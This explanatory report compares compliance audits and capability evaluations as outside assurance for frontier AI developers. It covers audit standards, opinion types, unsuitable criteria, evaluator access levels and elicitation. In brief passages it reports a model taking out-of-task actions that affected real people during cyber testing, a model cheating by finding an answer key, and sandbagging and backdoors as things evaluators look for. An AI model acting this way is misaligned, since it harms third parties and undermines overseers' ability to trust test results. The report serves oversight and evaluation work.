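# Compliance Audits and Capability Evaluations as External Assurance for Frontier AI

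## What are the two forms of outside assurance?

External assurance is an independent check on an organisation that gives other people grounds to rely on a claim. For companies that build artificial intelligence, it takes two main forms. A compliance audit is an independent examination of whether the company met stated obligations, and it ends in a signed opinion. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially abilities that could cause serious harm, and it ends in a technical finding. Audits come from accounting, where outsiders have checked company books for well over a century, while capability evaluations developed within AI research and have existed as a trade for only a few years.

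Government plans now include both forms. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes an outside check on their safety controls. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has set a deadline for the auditor to finish.

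### One release, two checks

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. The company's published rules require it to test the final version for biological and cyber abilities before launch and to get a named executive's approval.

An auditor starts from those rules and the relevant statute. She asks for the test logs and compares their dates with the date of the release decision. She reads the minutes of the meeting where the executive approved the launch, interviews some of the safety staff, and confirms that the company published the legally required report on its website. In her opinion, the company met its obligations with one exception: it trained the model for another two weeks after the tests, so it never tested the version it plans to sell.

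An evaluator tests the model itself rather than reading meeting minutes, preferably using a copy with its refusals switched off. He asks it to troubleshoot the laboratory steps that stop most amateurs from growing a pathogen, and he places it in a mock corporate network to see how far it can get. He finds that the model gives patchy help in the laboratory and reaches the network's most sensitive server in three out of ten attempts.

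The result of a compliance audit doesn't determine the result of a capability evaluation, or vice versa. A company can keep every promise in a weak rulebook and still release a dangerous model, or skip half its tests and release one that turns out to be harmless.

A company like this one is a frontier developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their definition of a developer includes both companies that train such models from scratch and those that significantly extend what an existing one can do. They define frontier models by capability because it bears most directly on risk. Lawmakers tend to use the amount of computation used in training, sometimes together with revenue, presumably because an official can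 check a number more easily than a ranking.

The company's published rules are its safety framework. Most frameworks work in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers. In the first stage, the company tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological or nuclear weapon. If it has, the company moves to the second stage, where it adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model. The auditor treats the framework as a list of promises, while the evaluator uses it mostly as a source of thresholds, some of which he may think are badly chosen.

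The company will also publish a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its test results, behaviour and risks. System cards often cite outside findings, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and some of those findings rely on non-public information. So a card can contain an evaluator's results and also be a set of claims for an auditor to check.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

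Accountants' standard reference for this kind of work is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on matters other than historical accounts. An engagement needs at least three parties: a responsible party, who answers for the thing being examined; a practitioner, who examines it; and intended users, who will use the report to make decisions. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party or an intended user. The responsible party can be an intended user, but not the only one.

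That last rule still allows the responsible party and the user to belong to the same organisation. *The five elements*, a plain-language guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), allows management to be the responsible party and the board to be the user. A confidential report to an AI company's directors could therefore count as assurance, though it would give the public no assurance.

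Besides the parties, assurance requires a subject matter, criteria (the benchmarks the practitioner measures it against), enough good evidence, and a written conclusion. The two checks on the imagined release meet these requirements differently.

| Part | Compliance audit | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The developer, for its conduct | The developer, for its model |
| Practitioner | An auditor who knows evidence and controls | An evaluator who knows machine learning, or the hazard itself |
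| Intended users | Regulators, directors, customers, the public | Often the developer's own safety team first, then governments and readers of the system card |
| Subject matter | What the company did over a period | What one version of a model can do |
| Criteria | The law and the safety framework | A danger threshold, where one exists |
| Evidence | Logs, minutes, contracts, interviews | Test scores, transcripts, experts' gradings |
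| Conclusion | An opinion on whether the company complied | A measurement, with an account of how the tester got it |

The accountants' scheme does not rule out capability evaluations. The IAASB lists compliance with regulation as a possible subject matter, but it also lists the capacity of a facility and the fitness for purpose of a software package, which are fairly close to the abilities of a model. Compliance audits and capability evaluations differ mainly in who does the measuring and who decides what to measure.

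The board distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, often the company, measures the subject matter against the criteria, and the practitioner checks the result for serious misstatements. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. An audit of a developer's statement that it followed its framework would be an attestation engagement. A capability evaluation looks more like a direct engagement, since the evaluator produces the result.

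Direct work carries an extra duty to make sure the measuring instruments are accurate. The IAASB gives the example of a company's greenhouse gas statement. A practitioner on a direct engagement must calibrate the monitoring devices or check that someone else did so properly, which is not required of someone who merely compiles the figures. An evaluator's instrument is the test together with the effort put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. An evaluator who runs a standard set of questions once and records the score has only compiled a figure. People outside the company care about whether that score is close to what a determined user could get the model to do, and a single run does not establish this.

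The choice of what to measure causes more trouble. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides the nature, timing and extent of the work, and has to do more if something unexpected turns up. The IAASB contrasts this with an agreed-upon procedures engagement, which it does not class as assurance. There, the practitioner carries out steps agreed in advance with the client and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. Many capability evaluations seem closer to this second kind of engagement. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Evaluators in that position may do excellent technical work, but by the accountants' standard they are still reporting the results of procedures someone else chose.

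### Audit, evaluation and verification

Many writers use "audit" for any form of outside assurance, and some use it for nearly the opposite of what an accountant would expect. Brundage and colleagues offer the most useful definitions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment means either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, carried out by a qualified party to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

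Suppose the imagined company states in its system card that it tested the model with refusals switched off. Someone who checks the logs to see whether that happened is verifying a claim, while someone who switches refusals off and reruns the tests is evaluating the model. The auditor may rely on both, but she must also judge whether the company met the obligation. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI audit" to include the evaluator's work as well as the auditor's, so their term is much broader than "compliance audit".

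Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define the terms differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They take from earlier work a distinction between process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties and capabilities of its systems. They reserve "audit" for the technology-oriented kind and call the combination "assurance". For them, an audit mostly comes after deployment and looks for faults, while assurance covers the whole life of a system and aims to improve it. They chose "assurance" because they want companies to volunteer for the process and think "audit" sounds punitive. Still, a reader from an accounting firm would find "audit" used for examining a system's outputs instead of a company's conduct.

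Policy documents are no more consistent. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens AI auditors, who verify safety protocols and legal compliance, to financial accounting firms. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for any assessment, evaluation, audit or verification by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's report uses nearly the same phrase more narrowly, expressly excluding auditing practices and regulatory compliance.

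This distinction matters more now that companies are making promises in these terms. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the September accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside check, and an independent committee of the board. For the outside check, each company must engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026) to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The signatories may therefore hire from either profession, but the task is closer to an auditor's. An evaluator could do part of it by attacking the safeguards to see whether they hold, but not by measuring only what the underlying model can do. The December commitments,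 as Stan lists them, mention only an "external auditor", and it is hard to tell whether the drafters meant anything by omitting "evaluator".

### Who does the checking

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her description of the market is fair. Assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence, and technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, but neither background qualifies a person to judge everything.

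The assurance side consists of accounting firms and specialist assessment firms such as Desai's. Much of their technology work is the SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on a service company's controls over matters such as security. Some are moving towards testing. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination with a certificate for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

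The specialist evaluators are small research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside bodies can do rigorous and secure work on frontier models, and it describes three services that developers want from them. In confirmation, the evaluator reviews or repeats the developer's own tests. It might ask, for instance, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In robustness work, the evaluator uses its own methods to try to reach the same conclusion or refute it. In supplementation, it adds expertise or staff to the developer's internal testing. This may be valuable, but it is hard to see as a check on the developer, and the Forum itself says it is less about evaluating safety claims.

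Governments also test models directly, chiefly through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety issues before release, which developers then fixed. Government testers may have an advantage in fields where the relevant knowledge is classified, but they do not normally give a formal opinion on whether the company kept its promises. Some legislators and advocates also want independent verification organisations, which would certify models against specific claims or requirements.

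### Two tests for any method

Outside assurance is worth having only if its method finds real hazards and people outside the company can rely on its conclusion. They must also be able to check that conclusion as far as secrecy allows.

Audits are better set up for others to rely on, with a fixed form of report, known criteria, and a practitioner who answers for the conclusion. The advantage of an evaluation is that someone else can run the test again, though this is difficult in practice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a replicator needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure. Models' answers also vary from one run to the next, and the lack of technical standards makes it difficult to compare different evaluators' results.

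The fixes that followed government testing are evidence in favour of evaluation as a way to address hazards, although little has been published about exactly what the testers found. The precedent for audits is less encouraging. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology judges that its scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Audits are limited by the obligations they check. Evaluators have trouble keeping their methods up to date, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods.

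The imagined release shows how an evaluator and an auditor can both miss a hazard. The evaluator tested the copy the company gave him, which may well have predated the last two weeks of training, and he could not have known this from his results. The auditor knew about those two weeks but could not find out whether they had made the model more dangerous.

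## How does a compliance audit arrive at an opinion?

The auditor of the imagined release decided that the company had met its obligations with one exception. Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), she must complete a series of steps before giving that opinion, and at some of them she may have to turn the job down. She spends most of her time gathering evidence, but much of the opinion's value depends on her earlier decision about whether the company's promises are precise enough to check.

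### Accepting the engagement

Before she signs a contract, the auditor must have no reason to doubt her independence, and her team must have the right skills between them. She then checks the IAASB's preconditions. The subject matter must be possible to identify and measure consistently, and the criteria must be suitable and available to the report's readers. She must also expect to get the evidence she needs, and the job must have a "rational purpose". To judge the purpose, the board suggests considering, for example, which topics the company wants to leave out, who chose the criteria, and whether the client mainly wants to attach the auditor's name to its own document.

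If a precondition is missing and the client won't fix this, the auditor must refuse the engagement unless the law requires her to do it, in which case she still cannot claim to have followed the standard. She must also refuse if the client restricts her work so much that she expects to be unable to reach a conclusion. This rule would probably apply to an AI company that withheld its test logs.

### Three claims and five tests

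Suitable criteria have five characteristics. Relevant criteria produce results that help readers make decisions. Complete criteria include everything that could reasonably affect those decisions. Reliable criteria let different practitioners reach much the same result in similar circumstances. ICAEW specifies "similarly qualified practitioners", which is useful for AI, where two accountants might agree only because neither understands the test. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria make sense to the report's readers.

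An auditor can measure the same subject against different suitable criteria and reach different results. In the IAASB's example of customer satisfaction, one company might count the complaints it resolved, while another counts repeat purchases within three months. But vague descriptions of what someone expects are never suitable. An auditor can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body with an open process, unless something suggests otherwise. She cannot presume this of a safety framework that a developer wrote for itself, so she has to examine whether it is suitable.

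Suppose the imagined company asks her to confirm three claims in its system card.

| Test | "The external evaluator had 20 business days" | "Elicitation was state of the art" | "The remaining risk is acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps readers judge how thorough the testing could have been | Helps readers judge how close the score is to the model's full ability | Closest to what readers want to know |
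| Completeness | Leaves out which version the evaluator had, and with what access | Depends on which methods the company counts | Depends on which risks the company counts |
| Reliability | Two auditors will agree once someone defines the first day | Two experts could easily disagree | Nobody has an agreed way to measure it |
| Neutrality | Little room for bias after that | The company can choose a flattering comparison | The company judges a risk that falls mostly on others |
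| Understandability | Clear to anyone | Clear only to readers who can see the comparison | Readers cannot tell what would count as unacceptable |

The auditor can attest to the first claim. The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for general-purpose models. Checking it is mostly a matter of counting, but she has to settle when the count begins. If the company counts from the day the contract was signed, and the evaluator's login first worked four business days later, he had 16 days and the claim is wrong. She would check the access logs and also ask the evaluator, since evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable. The claim's main weakness is that it may be incomplete, because the evaluator could have had the full 20 days with an outdated copy of the model. She should therefore ask the company to state the model version and level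 of access alongside the number.

The second claim cannot be checked as it stands. "State of the art" describes an expectation, and the company could defend it by comparing itself with almost anyone. The claim becomes checkable if the company fixes a benchmark before testing begins. The benchmark might set requirements that each leave a record: a copy of the model with refusals switched off, a named set of software tools, at least ten attempts at each task, and a score no lower than the best published result for that model on a particular test by a particular date.

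The auditor may need a machine learning expert to read those records. The IAASB allows this if she assesses the expert's competence and objectivity, learns enough about the field to follow the work, and judges whether it is adequate for her purposes. She remains solely responsible for the conclusion. In January 2026 the board amended several standards to match new provisions on external experts in the international ethics code for accountants, as RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts* explains.

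She would then conclude that the elicitation met the benchmark on the date of the test, but not that it was state of the art, because the benchmark might omit a method that skilled attackers already use, or a better method might appear a month later. She could reasonably insist that the company drop "state of the art" from the system card, since the IAASB treats specially designed criteria as unsuitable if they produce a misleading report.

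The third claim would remain hard to support even with a better benchmark, because "acceptable" is a judgement about the future, and people who agree on every test result can still disagree about it. If a legislature set a numerical limit on risk, the auditor would still need a consistent way of measuring the risk to compare it with the limit.

The auditor can, however, examine how the company reached its judgement. She can check whether it wrote down its threshold before seeing the results, whether it considered every hazard listed in its framework, and whether the executive who approved the launch saw both the favourable and unfavourable findings. Auditors already treat financial forecasts in much this way. The IAASB's sample opinion is that a forecast is "properly prepared", which does not mean it will come true. The board also allows an engagement to cover one checkable aspect of a larger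 subject, though the report may then have to make clear that it does not cover the whole. That warning seems essential here, because many readers would take "the company followed its process for judging risk" to mean "the risk is low".

### From plan to evidence

Once she has workable criteria, the auditor plans her work around the parts of the company's statement that are most likely to be wrong. She asks managers about any actual, suspected or alleged breaches they know of, and about what the company's internal auditors have found. She can discuss the plan with the company, but revealing too much about the timing and detail of her checks would make them predictable. In the imagined release, an obvious place to look is the period between the last test and the launch, when a company under commercial pressure might keep improving the model.

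She then tests controls, which are the measures a company uses to prevent or catch its own mistakes. The imagined company might have release software that blocks a launch unless the model going on sale has the same identifier as the model that was tested. For a high level of assurance, she has to judge whether the relevant controls are well designed and confirm that they are in place, and she can't do this only by asking the staff responsible. She must also test whether the controls worked if she intends to rely on them, or if other evidence would not be enough on its own. The second condition could often apply to an AI developer. If a framework covers thousands of internal uses of a model, nobody can check each one, so the auditor has to know whether the system for recording them works.

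The auditor uses substantive tests to check directly whether the company complied. She can inspect records, watch a procedure, confirm facts with outsiders, redo calculations, repeat a procedure herself, compare figures to spot oddities, or ask people questions. For the imagined release, she compares the identifier in the test logs with that of the released model, finds that they differ, and traces the difference to two further weeks of training. If the release software should have stopped this, that control has failed too, and she has to reconsider anything else she relied on it for.

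The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs the yearly audits that very large online platforms undergo under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires auditors both to examine the internal controls for every obligation and to analyse separately whether the platform complied. Where they have reasonable doubts, they must also run tests, including tests of algorithms.

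The IAASB treats what an auditor observes herself as more reliable than what she infers, and a record made at the time of a meeting as more reliable than what someone later remembers of it. When two sources conflict, she has to investigate further until she resolves the conflict. Near the end, she asks management to confirm in writing that it has given her everything relevant, and a refusal is itself evidence. But she may accept documents as genuine unless she has a reason to doubt them, so an ordinary compliance audit is a poor way to catch a company that skilfully forges its logs.

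### The opinion and the report

The auditor now has to decide how much the two untested weeks matter. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the people who rely on the report. The board's example is a company that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke the tenth. The board advises the auditor to consider how significant the tenth provision is and how it relates to the other nine, but it gives no formula.

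If a problem is material, the form of the auditor's opinion depends on the problem's cause and whether it is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular parts of the company's statement or if it affects a substantial proportion of the statement. A flawed disclosure can also be pervasive if it is fundamental to a reader's understanding.

| Cause | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
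|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds a breach or a false statement | Qualified: the company complied "except for" this matter | Adverse: the company did not comply |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified: the company complied "except for" whatever the missing evidence might have shown | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no conclusion |

The imagined auditor gave a qualified opinion, but another auditor could have defended an adverse one because the executive approved the launch based on results for a different version of the model. The breach therefore arguably undermines the approval too, and with it most of the framework's purpose. If the company had lost its test logs, the auditor would instead have had to qualify her conclusion for lack of evidence, disclaim it, or withdraw.

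Confusing these forms can mislead readers. The DSA rules allow only "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative" opinions, and call for an explanation when the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers the social network X from August 2024 to June 2025. The accounting firm could not test ten provisions because the Commission had opened proceedings over them. BDO labelled its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)", but explained that it lacked enough evidence to form a conclusion, which is how a disclaimer is worded. It added that the result would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Someone who saw only the label would think BDO had found X in breach.

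Besides giving the opinion, the auditor's signed and dated report must identify the criteria, each party's responsibilities, any significant limits on what anyone could measure, and the work behind the conclusion. The IAASB does not let the auditor report through a symbol alone, so a company could display a seal on its website only if the full report were also readily available. The auditor's conclusion about a process covers only the period she examined, which is a serious limitation when a developer may change its model the following week.

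### Reasonable and limited assurance

So far the imagined auditor has been working towards reasonable assurance, which the European Commission describes as "high but not absolute". She states her conclusion positively, writing that in her opinion the company complied in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor states the conclusion negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the company failed to comply.

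The difference is mainly in how she gathers evidence. For limited assurance, she can rely more on interviews and on comparing figures, examine fewer items, and do little or no testing of controls. For the imagined release, she might read the framework, interview the head of safety, and check the dates on a summary of the tests. If she never compared the model identifiers, she would miss the two weeks and truthfully report that nothing had come to her attention.

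Limited assurance must, at a minimum, raise readers' confidence by "clearly more than inconsequential" amounts. If the auditor finds something that suggests a material error, she must also keep investigating until she can confirm it or rule it out. Above that minimum, the level of assurance varies widely and can come close to reasonable assurance, so two limited conclusions with identical wording can rest on very different amounts of work. The IAASB therefore expects a limited assurance report to include a fuller summary of the work and a statement that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

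### When the company writes the criteria

A correctly performed audit can give readers almost no information if its criteria come from the company being audited. The DSA requires platforms to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights. The X audit defines that phrase as "Performed in accordance with X's policies", and BDO reached a positive conclusion. By that definition, X would be acting proportionately even if its policies were disproportionate. The European Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks that platforms supply, so this was not simply a lapse by BDO. The same thing could happen with an AI developer whose framework promises "whatever testing the safety team considers appropriate". An auditor could correctly confirm that the developer had kept this promise, but the promise would be hard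 to break.

ISAE 3000 gives accountants two ways to deal with questionable criteria, disclosure and refusal. Readers must have access to the criteria, and it may be relevant for the report to state where they came from and, if they don't come from a law or a recognised body, why the auditor considers them suitable. An auditor who sees in advance that the criteria are unsuitable must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If she discovers the problem later, she must consider withdrawing, and if she stays she must qualify her conclusion, make it adverse or disclaim it. The IAASB recommends an adverse conclusion when biased criteria distort the results in a material and pervasive way.

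Disclosure helped somewhat in the X case, since anyone who opens the report can see that the definition is circular. But it helps only people who read the definition, and a company will usually quote the conclusion without it. The case gives less reason to trust that auditors will refuse unsuitable definitions, because BDO accepted this one. BDO wrote that it had followed ISAE 3000, so it presumably judged the definition suitable.

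The replies also work less well against criteria that are clear and public but lax. Vague criteria fail the reliability test and hidden ones fail the access requirement, but lax criteria can pass both, which makes them much harder to reject. Suppose a framework requires a ten-question biology quiz before each release and treats a score below eight as safe. Two auditors would score the quiz identically, and any reader could follow it. An auditor could still reject it as incomplete because it omits things that would change a reader's mind, such as whether the model can help with practical laboratory work. To do that, she would have to know what a good biological evaluation looks like and tell her client that its safety threshold is inadequate. Few auditors are likely to be confident enough to do this without outside support.

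The more dependable remedy is for someone other than the company to write the criteria. The IAASB leans toward this view, observing that an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users chose the criteria or helped choose them.

### Whether to start with limited assurance

AI assurance is young, and a modest conclusion might be more honest than a confident one. Sustainability reporting offers a precedent. Practitioners in that field at first relied on the broad principles of ISAE 3000, according to *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) from ICPAK, Kenya's institute of accountants. They now have a dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, which covers both limited and reasonable assurance. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) also provides eight sample reports, some with modified conclusions.

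AI assurance is at a much earlier stage. The IAASB has no standard specific to AI, and its recent guidance on AI concerns the tools auditors themselves use. In the second half of 2025, the board held roundtables with more than 240 participants on how AI and other technologies affect audit and assurance work, according to a summary from the IAASB (2026). It is also publishing a four-part series of guides to help firms apply quality management standards to their AI tools. Neither project covers how to examine an AI developer. An updated work plan from the IAASB (2026) adds "other subject matter-specific assurance engagements", which could eventually include AI, but the board is still gathering information and has not decided what to do next.

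The EU had planned to phase in sustainability assurance, starting with limited assurance. The Commission could then adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found the change feasible. Lawmakers dropped this second step in February 2026 to avoid raising companies' costs, according to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). They also postponed the deadline for common limited assurance standards from October 2026 to July 2027, while acknowledging that the lack of such standards was adding to companies' problems with assurance providers. Limited assurance remains mandatory, as Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026) confirms. An AI law that started with limited assurance could easily stay there too, since the companies that would pay for reasonable assurance would have the same reason to oppose it.

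Limited assurance would also fix less than it appears to. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are equally unsuitable for limited assurance, so "the remaining risk is acceptable" fails as a criterion at either level. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance partway through. The IAASB also warns that the consequences of a wrong conclusion can be so grave for users that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. It does not mention AI, but safeguards against biological weapons seem a fair example.

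A better option may be to mix the levels. The board allows separate conclusions on different parts of a company's statement, each with its own level of assurance. The imagined auditor could give reasonable assurance on whether the company tested the version it released and whether the executive approved the launch beforehand, because testing and approval both leave dated records. She could give limited assurance on more diffuse matters, such as how consistently staff reported minor incidents over the year. She would give no assurance on whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

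## What can a capability evaluation establish?

Neither a compliance audit nor a capability evaluation measures remaining risk directly, but the evaluation comes closer because it tests the hazard itself. Evaluators choose a threat, design a task to represent it, get access to the model, draw out its ability and score the result. They then compare the score with a threshold and work out what it means outside the test.

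The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range AISI has built. A cyber range is a simulated company network that models try to break into. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

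### From a threat to a task

A threat scenario describes who might cause harm and what the model would contribute. In Zero Energy's scenario, roughly, someone tells a model to break into a fairly well-defended company and then leaves it to work on its own. The details matter because a test for one scenario can reveal little about another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, distinguishes helping a person with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon from replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

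The evaluator then needs a task that resembles the threat. In April 2026, AISI used an easier range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete it, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted weakness. This makes it much better evidence about real attacks, since a planted weakness guarantees that a way in exists.

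Tasks also go out of date. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It scored only 39% on a version OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may simply be harder. Either way, the old version could no longer distinguish a very capable model from a more capable one.

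Making a task more realistic can make it more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI used to give models internet access during cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These changes were sensible, but restricting a model's internet access also makes it slightly less representative of a model an attacker would use.

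### How much the evaluator can see

An evaluator's access to a model determines which methods they can use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, from black-box, where the evaluator sees the model's inputs and outputs, to white-box, where the evaluator can also inspect and alter the model's inner workings.

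| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions, answers and the model's written reasoning; a version without refusal training; safety filters off | Basic facts about training, safeguards and the developer's own tests; at least 20 business days | Finds obvious dangers and gives basic assurance |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Brings out hidden abilities and gives more precise estimates from fewer samples |
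| AL3 (white-box) | Also the model's internal activity and full control over fine-tuning | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data; more than 20 business days | Can uncover abilities that questioning misses, and possible sandbagging |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without serious security risks. AL3 is harder because an evaluator who can see a model's internals might be able to reconstruct parts of it. They also say one kind of access does not replace another. An evaluator with full documentation but only black-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Giving the evaluator more time also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model during the evaluation, as happened with the imagined release.

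Evaluators often get less access than AL1 provides. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and its visible reasoning for 10 business days, but relied mainly on other information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Unless the law requires access, it also depends heavily on the developer's goodwill. Earlier in the year, four developers gave METR their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

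Black-box testing can provide useful evidence of a model's capabilities. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares it to biology without a microscope and says that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That criticism is fair for tests that try to establish a model's hidden tendencies, but it fits Zero Energy poorly, because evaluators can verify a completed break-in without relying on the model's account.

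### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Once access is settled, the evaluator can try to elicit the model's capabilities by improving its instructions, giving it better tools, fine-tuning it, or letting it work for longer. This takes time, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so their elicitation can be shallow.

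The simplest form of elicitation is to try again. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Whether an evaluation finds a dangerous ability can depend on how many attempts the evaluator's budget allows. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten, and about 64% with fifty. If evaluators report the ability whenever they see at least one success, an evaluator who makes one attempt will almost certainly report nothing, while one who makes fifty will probably report a danger.

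The larger budget of attempts is often more realistic. If each attempt cost $50, as the fastest Zero Energy run did, fifty would cost $2,500, which many criminals could afford. But an attacker cannot always keep trying. Fifty noisy attempts on one company would probably alert somebody, and a failed laboratory procedure can use up weeks and scarce materials. The evaluator should therefore choose *k*, the number of attempts, to match the threat scenario and publish it with the result.

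Repeated attempts may also not be independent. Suppose a model always breaks into one network in fifty and never into the other forty-nine. Its average success rate is 2%, but fifty attempts on one randomly chosen network would still have only a 2% chance of producing any success, because if the first attempt failed, the rest would fail for the same reason. An evaluator can check for this by reporting results for each task instead of only an average.

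### Why success and failure carry different weight

A genuine success proves that the model has the ability under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that the evaluator did not find the ability with the tools and number of attempts used. A model that fails twelve times in a row could still have a fairly high success rate. If it succeeded on 22% of attempts, it would fail all twelve in about one of every twenty such tests.

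In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit without more hard tasks. METR had a similar problem with an early version of Mythos Preview, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took 16 hours or more. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

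Evaluators also need to check successes. METR could not produce a robust figure of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert presents this as a case of a model cheating. A model that succeeds by finding the answer key demonstrates a different ability from the one the evaluator wanted to measure.

### Whether the score means what it appears to mean

An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the ability it is meant to test rather than a fault in the test. It has external validity if the result holds under the real conditions people care about. It is reproducible if another team, following the same procedure on the same model, would get much the same result.

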